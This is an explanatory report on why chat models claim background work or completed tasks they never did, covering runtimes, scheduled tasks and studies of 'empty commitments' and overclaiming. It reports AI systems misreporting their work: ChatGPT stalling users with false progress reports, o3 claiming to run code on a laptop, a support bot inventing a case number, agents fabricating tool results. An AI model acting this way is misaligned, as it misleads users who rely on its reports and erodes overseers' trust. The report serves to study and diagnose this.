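# Why chat-based language models claim background work and finished tasks they cannot have done

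## What a chat model can do within one response

Chat-based language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are programs that reply in writing to written messages. People use them to answer questions and do jobs such as translating a manuscript or summarising several hundred pages of interviews. Sometimes the model writes that it has started and will have the work ready in an hour, that the job is in a queue, or that the translation is complete and ready to download. In some of these cases no program is running, no queue exists and there is no translation.

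Whether such a reply is false depends on the software around the model. The model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Ordinary software, called the runtime, provides the rest of what a user experiences as a chat. It stores the conversation, determines which tools the model has, and starts the model again when there is something new to answer.

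### One message, step by step

Suppose a user uploads a long report and asks for a two-page summary. The runtime first assembles a single input. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the product operator's instructions and is usually hidden from users. The runtime then adds descriptions of the available tools, followed by every earlier message in the conversation, the text of the uploaded file (or as much of it as the runtime passes on) and the new request.

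The model handles all this in units called tokens. For the Gemini models, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are 60 to 80 English words, according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*. A short word like "cat" can be one token, while a long word breaks into several.

The model uses the input to calculate a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The runtime picks one, usually from among the most likely, and adds it to the end of the text. The model then repeats the calculation on the longer text, and hundreds or thousands of these steps produce the reply. A model without tools therefore does the work of summarising as it writes the summary, and cannot carry on that work in the background while it chats. Many current models write out reasoning before the visible answer, but that reasoning also consists of tokens, and the model produces it before the reply ends.

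The model needs a tool call to do anything other than write. A tool call is a structured request that other software carries out, such as the name of a weather lookup together with the city "Paris". According to OpenAI's *Async tool calling*, an ordinary call pauses the model until the result arrives. The runtime runs the lookup and adds the result to the text, and the model continues writing from there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification page for one of the company's leading models, lists ten tools, including web search, a code interpreter and computer control. The model can use a tool only if a developer includes it in the request, so the same model may be able to do completely different things in two products.

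A reply ends when the model generates an end marker or reaches a length limit. The runtime then displays the reply and returns control to the user. One turn covers everything from the arrival of the user's message to this point, including tool calls. After the turn, computation for that conversation stops, and the servers process other users' requests.

A model can do a great deal of work in one turn before control returns to the user. A runtime that keeps returning tool results to the model can keep it working for as long as the operator is willing to pay. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a page from Amazon's cloud service, describes that Anthropic model as able to work autonomously on tasks that last several days. After the turn ends, the model does no more work unless other software starts it again.

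### What survives until the next turn

Engineers call this arrangement stateless because the model has no running process between turns and no private memory of what it was doing. When the user writes again, the runtime gives the model a new input made of stored text followed by the new message. In OpenAI's interface, a developer can have the server do this by sending the identifier of the previous response, which points to the stored record. OpenAI notes that even when the model has used a tool to ask the user a question, the response does not stay open until the answer arrives.

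For example, a user might ask for a market analysis at three o'clock, receive the reply "I'll have this for you in an hour", and return at four to ask whether it is ready. If no other software is involved, the model's input at four o'clock is the text from three o'clock plus the new question. The model has not worked on the analysis in between, and nothing in the input shows that an hour has passed unless the runtime adds the time of day.

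Two features of current products can make a model look more continuous than it is. Memory across conversations saves notes as text and inserts them into later inputs. Caching lets servers reuse their calculations on text they have already processed, and OpenAI charges $1 per million cached input tokens for GPT-6 Astra instead of the usual $10. The cache does no new calculations while the user is away.

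### How much fits into one response

The context window and the output limit constrain each response. The context window is the maximum amount of text, in tokens, that the model can take into account at once, including its own output. The output limit is the maximum number of tokens it can write in one response. A turn is one response unless the model calls tools, in which case it may contain several, because the model can write again after each tool result.

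The figures below for the OpenAI and Anthropic models come from OpenAI's specification and Anthropic's *Models overview*. Those for Gemini 4 Argon come from two sources. *From coding to cyber defence* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Google raised the output limit from 64,000 tokens to one million, while AI Toolbox (2026), which sells browser extensions for chat products, gives 65,536 tokens as the default for one reply.

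| Model | Context window (tokens) | Output limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 for input | 128,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1,000,000 | 128,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1,048,576, shared by input and output | 65,536 by default, up to about 1,000,000 |

Gemini's default and maximum output limits are probably compatible. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* mention outputs of up to 1,048,576 tokens together with a "continuation_token" for a sister model, Gemini 4 Neon for cyber. This suggests that developers have to request very long outputs and collect them in linked pieces.

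At Google's ratio of words to tokens, 128,000 tokens are roughly 77,000 to 102,000 English words, about the length of a novel. Reasoning uses part of the same allowance. Claude can read much more than it can write in one response. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text, so a 500-page book fills only a fifth of Claude's context window. A full translation of that book would also need about 200,000 tokens, well over what Claude can write in one response. A request can therefore seem reasonable to the user, and the whole source text can fit in the context window, even though the model cannot produce the full result in one response.

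Users of chat apps often get a smaller context window than these figures, which apply to access through a programming interface. AI Toolbox lists the Gemini app's window as 32,000 tokens without a paid plan, 128,000 on the cheapest paid plan and a million on the higher ones. By Anthropic's estimate of tokens per page, 32,000 tokens is about 80 pages.

A model's reply can end far below its output limit. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 3 output limited to ~4k tokens instead of 65k*, a user described repeatedly asking Gemini 3 Flash for very long documents. The published limit was 65,536 tokens, yet the replies ended at around 3,000. Each time, the interface returned the code for a normal stop rather than the one for hitting the limit, which means that the model had ended the reply itself. This is one person's test of a model that has since been superseded.

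### What a real background job needs

Work can continue after the reply has ended only if a computer runs it as a job that does not depend on the chat window. The job needs an identifier so that other software can find it again, a status that shows whether it has finished, and a way to deliver the result.

OpenAI offers all of this to developers as "background mode", because reasoning models can take several minutes on a hard problem and a connection held open that long may time out. The developer's program sends an ordinary request with one extra setting, "background", switched on. OpenAI's server returns a response object with an identifier and a status before the text is ready. The program then checks the status at intervals, which is called polling, for as long as it is "queued" or "in_progress". OpenAI's sample code polls every two seconds.

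Once the status changes to anything else, the job has ended, whether or not it succeeded, and the program collects whatever text there is. The program can also cancel the job by its identifier. If the network connection drops, generation continues on OpenAI's side, and a program that was receiving the text live can reconnect and resume from the last numbered event. For customers on restricted data-retention terms, OpenAI deletes a result after roughly ten minutes unless it has been told to store it. Google Cloud lists a similar setting for Google's Interactions API.

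The developer's program sets background mode in the request, which it sends before the model writes anything. The model therefore cannot turn on background mode by writing that it is now working in the background. Background mode lets the developer's program disconnect while the model's turn is still in progress, but it does not let the model continue after the turn ends.

### Asynchronous tools, scheduled tasks and agents

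Despite its similar name, asynchronous tool calling hands off a different part of the work than background mode does. The developer's application runs a tool while the model continues writing. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for the weather in Paris and three essentials for any city trip. The model issues the weather call, which carries an identifier, and answers the packing question without waiting for the result. The application runs the lookup on its own machines and sends the result, labelled with the same identifier, in a later request. The model can report the temperature only after it receives that result.

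OpenAI says it does not run these tools or manage the jobs. If the application never sends the later request, the user will hear nothing, even if the lookup succeeded. In its sample instructions, OpenAI tells the model to use the actual result when it arrives and never to invent one.

With scheduled tasks, only a clock runs during the wait. OpenAI introduced them in ChatGPT in January 2025. *ChatGPT reveals the system prompt for ChatGPT Tasks* (2025), by the software developer Simon Willison, reproduces the instructions behind them, which he got from ChatGPT itself because OpenAI had not released them. The instructions give the model a tool called "automations", which takes a title, a schedule in a standard calendar format and a prompt phrased as though the user were writing to the model. At the set time, the runtime submits that prompt and starts a new turn. Willison received his test reminder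 by email.

Under these instructions, the model should briefly confirm a task after creating it, with wording such as "Got it! I'll remind you in an hour." It should not refer to tasks as a feature separate from itself. If the tool returns an error, the model should explain the error and must not claim to have set up the task. A correct confirmation in ChatGPT is thus worded like an unsupported promise elsewhere, in a friendly first person with a time attached. It is correct because the model used the tool to create the task before confirming it.

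In an agent product, a runtime gives the model tools and keeps calling it until a task is complete or has failed, often while the user does something else. OpenAI's Codex, for programming, and Deep Research, for long written investigations, work this way. Google Cloud lists a "deferred" service tier for its own Deep Research agent. The same model may serve both chat and agent products. According to Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), users of Gemini 4 Argon can choose between standard chat and autonomous tasks, including background tasks in more than 40 outside applications.

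### One sentence, several meanings

Whether "I'll have this for you in an hour" can be true depends on the product. In a plain chat with no scheduler or job system, it cannot be true, however capable the model is. In ChatGPT with scheduled tasks, it can be true of a reminder if the model made the tool call, but "I'm working on it now" would still be false for the whole hour. In an agent product, the work may be in progress, but the hour may be a guess. OpenAI's "queued" and "in_progress" statuses, for example, don't include an estimate of when the job will finish.

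The wording of the reply does not distinguish these cases. A developer can check the record of the turn for a job identifier or a tool call, but a user of an ordinary chat app often has no such record. The model can tell which kind of product it is running in only from its input. Unless the system prompt and tool descriptions make this clear, the fluent continuation of a request for a large piece of work may be a promise to get started.

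## Claims to be working in the background

In July 2025, Reddit user Emotional_Stranger_5 asked an OpenAI discussion group how to download a book. According to PC Gamer's *I have been fooled*, the user had spent two and a half months adapting stories from Indian mythology as a gift for local children, and wanted ChatGPT to improve the writing and add illustrations. For 16 days, the user believed that ChatGPT was assembling a 700-page illustrated edition in a 487 MB file. ChatGPT had produced only the messages in the conversation, and other members of the group explained, often with ridicule, that there was no book.

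The figure of 487 MB cannot have been a measurement, since no file existed. PC Gamer's reporter suspected that the 700 pages were equally arbitrary, because he doubted that anyone would write so much for children in under three months. He also wondered how a person could believe in such a book for two weeks, so he asked ChatGPT for an illustrated *Moby-Dick*. ChatGPT asked for the text, style instructions and a file format, then made one downloadable sample page with placeholder text where the pictures should go. When he was ready for the whole book, ChatGPT asked more questions about his preferences and wrote that its advanced PDF tools were temporarily unavailable, but that he could settle further details while he waited. The 16 days come from one anonymous user's account, but ChatGPT readily stalled the reporter in a similar way.

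The senior AI editor of the technology site TechRadar had a much smaller job. He wanted a spreadsheet made from nine photographs of printed tables, which held about 250 entries on the UK's first registered Brazilian jiu-jitsu black belts. His account, *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this*, probably dates from early 2026, because he spent part of the wait watching the second season of *Hijack*, which Apple TV began showing that January.

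ChatGPT told the editor that he could extract the text from the images with Google Docs or have ChatGPT transcribe the tables in stages. It strongly recommended its own transcription, saying that this would not mangle any names or lose any dates. The editor agreed, and ChatGPT wrote that its next message would contain a download link. After an hour without one, he asked how much longer it would take. ChatGPT answered "About 2–3 hours" and said it would assume a six-column layout unless he objected. It also wrote in one of its replies that stage 1 was in progress. The next day he found nothing. ChatGPT admitted only when he questioned it that it could not work between turns.

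Other users report similar false promises about other documents. AGorgeousMan, in *Incorrectly Claims to Generate Physical Documents*, reports that ChatGPT promised a 10-page film treatment as a Word file within an hour and never delivered it. Skylamar, in *ChatGTP Is Way, Way Off in Estimating When Project Will Be Done*, had uploaded a 39-page speech for updating. ChatGPT at one point estimated 30 minutes, and more than five days later it was still estimating six hours at every check, though the time left on a real job would normally shrink. It showed the user only the section on the first six of 29 slides and said this was because it was not working through the speech in order.

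Skylamar then switched to OpenAI's Deep Research agent and got an estimate of 24 to 48 hours. A real Deep Research run takes five to 30 minutes, according to a report another member had posted in the thread. A few days later ChatGPT wrote that the speech was finished and that it was finalising the upload, but no Word file arrived.

### When a promise is empty

These conversations mix promises with reports of progress. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, give an exact test for the promises. They start from a formal description of commitments that earlier researchers developed for software agents:

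c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

In a commitment, the debtor x owes the creditor y an action α once a condition φ holds. The debtor must act within a time window δ unless ρ releases it. Suppose a chatbot (x) tells a user (y), "When your test results arrive, I'll message you within the hour." The action α is sending the message, φ is the arrival of the results, and δ is the hour. The user could tell the chatbot not to bother, which would be ρ.

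The test covers actions due after the current turn. Tang and colleagues focus on promises triggered by something other than the user's next message. The trigger may be a time, an outside event, a later conversation or an unspecified "later", as in "I'll get back to you".

Whether a chatbot can keep such a promise depends on its affordances, written Φ<sub>A</sub>. These are its tools and their effects, plus four facts about the runtime: whether the chatbot can act after the turn, whether it can schedule actions or event triggers, whether it keeps memory across conversations, and whether it can give other people tasks. A promise is feasible if at least one sequence of steps under Φ<sub>A</sub> would carry out α when φ holds, within δ. If no such sequence exists, the promise is an empty commitment.

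An empty commitment is one the product has no way to keep when the model makes it, so a developer can detect it immediately from the text of that turn and the product's configuration. It differs from a broken promise, which was feasible when made but failed later, as when a chatbot sets a reminder and the scheduler crashes overnight.

Tang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of empty promise. A capability failure is a promise to do something that nothing in the tools or runtime can do, such as "I'll email you the summary" from a chatbot with no email tool, or "I'll remember that next time" from one with no memory across conversations. A temporal failure is a promise to act at a time when the model will not be running and nothing will start it, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" in a chat without a scheduler. An agentive failure is a promise that another person will act when the chatbot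 has no way to hand over the task. "A colleague will call you back today" is empty unless the chatbot can open a ticket or escalate the case to staff. Models made far more promises of this last kind when Tang and colleagues gave them the role of a utility company's support agent.

One promise can fail in several ways. In a chat with no tools, "I'll email you the summary tomorrow" fails on both capability and timing. Tang and colleagues record both and treat capability as the primary failure. This makes practical sense because a scheduler alone would not get the email sent. With the film treatment, the kind of failure depends on which tools ChatGPT had. If it could create Word files in that conversation, it could have written the treatment at once, and only delivering it later, "within an hour," was impossible. If it had no tool for creating files, the promise also failed on capability.

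A feasible promise can still go unkept if the model does not use the tool it has. Tang and colleagues call a promise anchored if the model makes a suitable tool call in the same turn, and unanchored if it does not. The table uses their labels, in this report's terms, for replies to the request "Remind me to pay the rent at nine tomorrow".

| Reply | Chat without a scheduler | Chat with a scheduler |
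|---|---|---|
| "I'll remind you at nine", with no tool call | Empty commitment (temporal failure) | Unanchored promise |
| "I'll remind you at nine", with a call that creates the reminder | Cannot occur | Anchored promise |
| "Done! Reminder set for nine", with no tool call | False completion claim | False completion claim |
| "I can't set reminders, but your phone's alarm can do it" | Deferral | Over-refusal |

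The same honest-sounding refusal is correct in one product and wrong in the other. The test puts replies that only ask a question, such as "Which day is the rent due?", in a catch-all category, even in a chat that could never set the reminder. A model can therefore stall without making a promise the test would catch. ChatGPT's questions about the illustrated *Moby-Dick* stalled in this way by each implying that the work would follow once the user answered.

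### What promising presupposes

The test draws on speech-act theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what people do by speaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* traces it to J. L. Austin, who pointed out that many sentences do more than describe the world. A person who says "I promise to meet you tomorrow" in the right circumstances makes a promise by saying it. Austin called acts that commit the speaker to a course of action, such as promising and betting, "commissives."

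A speech act can go wrong in two ways, which Austin called misfires and abuses. In a misfire, the speaker does not perform the act. A passer-by who announces a new name for an ocean liner has not named it, because he has no authority to do so. In an abuse, the speaker performs the act but violates one of its standards. Someone who promises to come to lunch with no intention of going has made a real promise, but an insincere one.

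Speakers can promise only future actions within their control. Control matters because a promise is supposed to give the other person something to rely on. Tang and colleagues apply this requirement to chatbots. When a model without tools writes that it will remind the user at nine, it already lacks the ability to do so.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a weaker version of the condition, under which a speaker cannot promise something that both parties can plainly see is impossible. The user waiting for the book did not know that ChatGPT could not work between messages, so the impossibility was not obvious to both. Under the weaker version, ChatGPT may therefore have made a promise that it had no means of keeping, though under the strict version it made no promise.

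A harder objection is that a chatbot may not be able to promise anything. Speech-act theorists usually hold that a promise expresses an intention, and it is unclear whether a language model has intentions. There is similar doubt about whether chatbots make assertions. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find strong arguments on both sides and propose an intermediate category, "proto-assertion", based on how assertion develops.

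The test for empty commitments avoids this dispute. It uses only the wording of the reply and a list of what the product can do. It assumes nothing about what the model intends or believes, so it cannot establish that a chatbot lied.

*In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which uses speech-act theory to work out norms for chatbots, judges a commissive, such as a promise, by whether the speaker honours the commitment. It also notes that conversational agents are well placed to make some commitments and not others. Judging by the outcome works for promises between people, who can usually do what they promise but sometimes don't. When a chatbot has no scheduler, its promise of later work can be judged as soon as it is made. In the book case, the user took 16 days to find out that ChatGPT would not deliver, but someone with a list of its tools could have worked this out from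 the first promise of later delivery.

### Promises and progress reports

"I'll send it tomorrow" and "Stage 1 is in progress" are different speech acts, though they leave the user with much the same belief. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit" and usually illustrate it with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list his wife wrote, while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he buys. At the checkout, the two lists contain the same items. If the trolley does not match the shopping list, the man has to change what is in the trolley, but if it does not match the detective's list, the detective has to change the list.

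A promise commits the speaker to doing something later, whereas a progress report is already true or false when the user reads it. ChatGPT's statement "Stage 1 is in progress" was false as soon as its turn ended, and nothing done afterwards could change that.

A developer can check a promise against what the product can do, but checking a progress report requires knowing what the product is doing now, which the list of tools does not show. A product may have a working job system and still display "I'm working on it" when the model never started a job. The same sentence can be true in an agent product such as ChatGPT Work. According to *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you*, OpenAI describes it as able to stay with a project for hours.

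In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI estimate how often a new model will misbehave by having it answer messages from real past conversations. Their list of 20 kinds of misbehaviour includes "Claims Background Work", which they define as the model telling the user that it is working in the background when it is not. Another category, "Misrepresenting Work Completion", covers models that claim to have completed a task or answered a question when they have not. A GPT-5 model reads the final reply in each conversation and the reasoning behind it, then decides whether the reply belongs in a given category. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, background-work claims were much rarer than false claims of completion.

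OpenAI's category covers replies that Tang and colleagues' labels miss. Their test for empty commitments checks for promises of later action, and their test for false claims checks for actions reported as complete. "Stage 1 is in progress" neither promises a later action nor reports a completed one. A developer who ran only their checker might not record a failure for that sentence, even though it was a main reason for the TechRadar editor to keep waiting. "About 2–3 hours" is harder to classify because it has no verb, but in context it implied both that work was under way and that a spreadsheet would follow.

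### Hard examples

Tang and colleagues wrote out their rules for human annotators, two of whom independently labelled the same 100 replies. The two annotators' agreement on the overall outcome was 0.94 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The categories are therefore clear enough for people to apply, although some sentences need care to label.

Tang and colleagues do not count promises like "Once you send the file, I'll review it" as empty, because the user's message will start a new turn in which the model can review the file. They report such promises separately, together with offers like "Want me to draft it?"

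*Foundations of Illocutionary Logic* (Searle and Vanderveken, 1985), a formal treatment of speech acts, distinguishes acts performed only if a condition holds from unconditional acts with conditional content. In "If it rains, I promise you I'll take my umbrella", the speaker makes the promise only if it rains. This has the form P → F(Q), where P is the condition, F is the type of act and Q is its content. A bet that a candidate will win if he gets a majority of the electoral votes is an unconditional act with conditional content. The sentence about the file fits either form, and on both readings the chatbot owes no review until the file arrives.

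However, the rule accepts some promises that are too large for the model to keep in the turn when they fall due. For example, "Once you send the manuscript, I'll translate all 500 pages" would pass, although the full translation would not fit into one response from Claude. The affordances in Φ<sub>A</sub> cover tools, timing, memory and other people, but not the output limit.

ChatGPT promised a download link in its "next message", but it could send that message only after the editor wrote again, and it didn't tell him so. When he did write, it gave him a time estimate instead of a link. If it had the tools to read the photographs and produce a spreadsheet file, it could have done at least part of the work in that turn but broke its promise instead. A user in the thread *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does* complains that ChatGPT likewise always promised delivery in the next message.

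Whether "Let me check that" is a claim of background work depends on what follows it in the same turn. If a tool call follows, the runtime carries out the check and the user gets the result before the turn ends. If the model stops after those words, the turn is over and nothing is being checked. Under the definition, the sentence is then a promise to act at some unspecified later time, which the model cannot keep in a plain chat. The sentence alone doesn't show which case applies, so a checker has to read the whole turn, including the tool calls.

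A promise inside text that the model writes for someone else does not commit the model. If a user asks for a cover letter and the draft includes "I will follow up next week", the promise is the applicant's. Speech-act theorists have long recognized that someone can say the words of a promise without making one, as when a person mumbles "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep. Software is worse than people at recognizing such cases. When Tang and colleagues ran their checker on old ChatGPT conversations, most of its false alarms came from stories, emails and role-play, or from models describing what they were about to do in the same reply.

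When a model says "I'll remind you at nine" but does not call the product's scheduler, it makes an unanchored promise. The user gets no reminder, just as with an empty commitment, but the developer has a different fault to fix, because the model had a scheduler and did not use it. Adding a scheduler to a plain chat can therefore turn empty commitments into unanchored promises without delivering any more reminders.

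Even an anchored promise may not be kept. Tang and colleagues check that the model called a suitable tool, but not that the details of the call match the promise. A model that promises a reminder at 9 a.m. but schedules it for 9 p.m. would pass their check.

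## Claims to have finished work that was never done

A user of a free chatbot typed "remind me to call Mr [name] in 2 days". The chatbot replied that it had set a reminder for 2pm, a time the user had not mentioned, and promised to remind the user then. The chatbot had no scheduler, calendar or other tools. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Liebel and colleagues, 2025) describes this exchange and many like it.

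The reply contains two falsehoods. The assurance about the future is an empty commitment, because nothing would start the model again in two days. "I have set a reminder" is a false completion claim, a statement that something is done when it is not. Someone who believes that work is still in progress will eventually ask for it, as the TechRadar editor did, but someone who believes that the reminder exists has no reason to ask and may find out that it doesn't only when the call has not been made.

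Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, define "overclaiming" by agents in a similar way. An agent overclaims when its final response claims an action or a level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts. Their example is an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened. The definition doesn't require judging the agent's intent, and it applies even if the agent's work is correct.

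### Errors, failed attempts and lucky answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to run a short script and report what it prints, and the right answer is 42.

| What happened in the turn | Reply | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The model ran nothing | "It should print 42" | Correct prediction, no claim to have run anything |
| The model ran nothing | "I ran it, and it prints 42" | False completion claim with a correct answer |
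| The model ran the script | "I ran it, and it prints 42, a prime number" | True completion claim with a factual error |
| The code tool returned an error | "I tried to run it, but the tool failed" | Honest report of a failed attempt |
| The code tool returned an error | "I ran it, and it prints 42" | False completion claim after a real attempt |

Researchers usually call a model's false statements "hallucinations" and judge them against the input or knowledge of the world. A false completion claim can be checked against the record of the turn. If a model says it ran a script that found 42 to be prime, anyone who knows arithmetic can see that 42 is not prime, but only the tool record shows whether the script ran. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' conversations, a chatbot worked through a homework problem on the Earth's effective temperature and got about 0.6 kelvin; the conventional answer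 is about 255. The answer was wrong, but the chatbot did write out the calculation, so it made no false claim about its work.

A model can give a correct answer and still make a false claim about how it reached it. Many of the programs that users pasted into the chatbot were short teaching exercises, and a model that has seen thousands of these can often predict the output without running anything. O'Brien and colleagues do not count such a prediction as fabrication if the model says nothing about its method. If the model adds that it ran the code, that statement is a false completion claim. The user may then trust the next output just as much, even if the program is too long for the model to predict its output.

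Cases in which the model tried to do the work but failed are harder to classify. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examines cases in which a well-formed call reaches the tool but returns nothing usable. The study separates honest reports of the failure from unfaithful refusals, hedged answers and invented values. Many earlier tests of tool use gave an honest report and an invented value the same score, since neither gives the user the value requested.

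In other cases the attempt succeeds only in part. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) classifies 339 false or unsupported claims that coding agents admitted to after a user objected. In one case, an agent merged code changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a repository and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request that the user wanted updated had not changed. The agent could truthfully have said that it had pushed the changes, but not that the task was done.

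Of the 339 claims, 69.3% overstated what the agent's work had achieved, often alongside real edits and passing tests. Only 13 misreported which actions the agent had taken, when it took them or what they changed. Agents with working tools therefore seem to exaggerate real work much more often than they invent actions. But the sample contains only claims that a user had challenged, and users may notice a feature that still fails more easily than a check that never took place.

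Studies define "overclaim" differently. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots by writing code, counts any report of success on a failed attempt as an overclaim. This would include an agent that moved the robot's arm, missed the object and reported success. Under Smyth and colleagues' definition, that report would be an overclaim only if the agent's context contained evidence of the miss.

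Their definition also excludes cases where an agent doesn't mention unfinished work. If an agent reviews 30 of 50 files and presents its findings without mentioning the other 20, it has stated nothing false. Smyth and colleagues call this an omission and group it with overclaims as "misleading", because in both cases the user may assume that the agent read everything.

An agent can also repeat another agent's false claim. Smyth and colleagues cite documentation for Claude Opus 5 in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents it delegates work to, without verifying them. When a subagent falsely reports that it has finished a task, the model reads that report in its input and may then tell the user that the work is done.

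### Fabricated compliance in programming chats

The reminder came from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations that people had with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models and could not search the web, execute code, accept files or remember earlier conversations. Any claim it made to have opened a link or run a program was therefore false, which makes the collection useful for studying such claims.

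O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to screen more than 11,000 English conversations containing Python code, and read 754 of them by hand. They found 450 in which the user seemed to expect an ability the chatbot lacked. They call these potential misconceptions because some users may only have been testing what the chatbot would do.

The chatbot sometimes refused such requests or answered with a caveat about its limits. Sometimes it substituted another task, such as supplying a script to draw a graph when the user had asked for the graph itself. It also attempted calculations without explaining how it reached the answer. O'Brien and colleagues use the term "fabricate compliance" for replies in which the model wrote as if it had done something it was not equipped to do.

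One such reply began "Sure! Here's the result of running the above code" and continued with invented output. In another, the chatbot claimed to have reviewed a source file on GitHub. When asked to attach a screenshot of a program's output, it gave a link to an image that did not exist. Another user listed eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The chatbot wrote a script to find out and displayed an "Output" block with two combinations. Both add up to 389, but one contains a 6 and the other a 14, neither of which was on the user's list.

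Some users noticed the chatbot's false claims. One asked it to call a random function to choose a rook's moves in a chess-like game, and it replied that the function had returned 3. Several turns later, the user asked whether it had really called a function, and the chatbot conceded that its numbers were "purely hypothetical examples". Another user, who had received a summary of the wrong article, replied with the title of the right one.

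Other users did not challenge the claims, but O'Brien and colleagues do not say how many. This would be hard to count from conversation logs, because a user who checks an answer elsewhere or gives up on the chatbot may leave no trace. The only chatbot responses they counted were explicit refusals. A search for phrases such as "I cannot" found at least one refusal in 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7%). The remaining conversations are not all fabrications, since they include caveats, substituted tasks and refusals worded differently.

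Indirect evidence suggests that when a chatbot pretends to complete a task, users keep believing it can do such tasks. Refusals appeared in 62.9% of the conversations in which users wanted images or other non-text output, but in only 25.3% of those that required internet access. A text-only chatbot has trouble faking a picture, but its summary of an article it has not read looks like any other summary. Using internet addresses as a rough stand-in for users, O'Brien and colleagues found that 26 of the 144 users who expected internet access did so in more than one conversation. No address appeared more than once among the 62 conversations about non-text output. Users may learn from failures they can see, but those who met a refusal may also have left for another product, and the data cannot separate these explanations.

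### o3 and its laptop

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, made more elaborate claims of this kind. For *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at the research lab Transluce collected over 1,000 conversations with a version that had no tool for running code. The model often described code it had supposedly run to answer a question, and in some transcripts it claimed to have run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

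A model's claim to have run code on a personal laptop outside ChatGPT is always false, while a claim to have used ChatGPT's code interpreter could be true in some products. The laptop claim can also make users less suspicious when the conversation has no record of code being run, because it seems to explain why the record is missing.

Transluce also compared o3 with other OpenAI models and found that the o-series reasoning models falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than the GPT-series models did. The problem therefore extended beyond one unfinished version of o3, and the extra reasoning training in the o-series had not removed it. Transluce proposed several causes, some related to how OpenAI trained these models.

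These models are all old now, but newer ones still falsely claim to have finished work. Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files, each small enough to fit in the model's context window. When a model left at least one file entirely unread, it explicitly claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time.

### An invented case number

Daniel Fisk Bennett, a counsellor and video maker in Washington state, needed to change the name on his Facebook page to his legal name to be paid for his videos. According to a 2026 report by the local television station KIRO 7, he spent days dealing with Facebook's AI support agent without making progress. He asked for a phone call or an email from a human, and then asked whether the bot was escalating his case or only saying so.

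The bot told Fisk Bennett, "I'm actually escalating it," gave him a case number and said he should soon hear from a human agent. Bennett later asked whether it had claimed to create a ticket just to satisfy him. It answered "Yeah, kinda" and said it had generated a fake case ID "to play along". It then offered to try creating a real support request.

The case number misled him more than the promise of a reply did. Support systems issue such numbers when they register a ticket, so customers reasonably treat one as a receipt. The bot could write one without a ticketing system, because a case number is just a short string of characters. ChatGPT's 487 MB book file was convincing for the same reason.

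The bot's confession is weaker evidence than it appears, because it came in answer to a leading question and the model generated it in the same way as the original claim. Meta's ticketing records would settle the matter, but the company did not reply to three requests for comment from KIRO 7 over ten days. Fisk Bennett filed a complaint with the state attorney general. His page name was corrected about a month after the trouble began, while the station was interviewing him.

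### Actions that the software never ran

A model can write the correct tool call and the user can still receive a false completion claim. This can happen in a common agent design where tool calls are part of the model's text. The model writes a line beginning "Action:" with the tool's name and the details of the call, and the runtime adds the result after "Observation:". The run ends when the model writes "Final Answer:".

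Hugging Face's *Dummy Agent Library*, a lesson in a course on building agents, shows a model making up a tool result. Asked about the weather in London, the model correctly writes a request to the weather tool. It then writes its own observation of partly cloudy skies and 12°C and gives that as the final answer, though no weather lookup has taken place. This happens because an observation is the most likely text to follow an action in this format, and the runtime has not been set to interrupt the model.

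The lesson fixes this with a stop sequence, which ends generation when a given piece of text appears. The runtime now stops the model at "Observation:", runs the weather function and inserts its output. The function is a dummy that always returns sunny weather with low temperatures, and this time the model reports that.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) found the same fault in a much larger experiment. Thirteen models handled tasks with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Gurram's harness (the runtime around each model) set no stop sequence, and its parser gave priority to any "Final Answer:" line in the model's text.

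Suppose a user of this system asks for a doctor's appointment on Tuesday at ten. The model writes an action with the correct patient, doctor and time, and immediately below it writes "Final Answer: Your appointment is booked for Tuesday at ten." The runtime finds the final answer, shows it to the user and ends the run without executing the action, so nothing is booked. If the runtime had stopped the model after the action and executed it before letting the model continue, the final answer could have been true.

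In one set of runs, the nine proprietary models produced 469 traces (logs of a run) in which no tool was executed. In 462 of them, the model had written an action and a final answer together. Some of these answers contained only placeholders or statements of intent, so they were not false claims. A language model acting as judge found invented actions or results in 272 of the 469 traces (the sum of Gurram's figures for each model).

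Even some of these 272 may not be false completion claims. Gurram counts both "Your appointment is booked" and "It is 31°C in Mumbai" as fabricated tool use. The first reports an action that never took place. The second does not mention a lookup, although a user who knows that the product has a weather tool will assume one. Under the narrower definition of a false completion claim, the temperature counts only if the reply also states or clearly implies that the model checked it.

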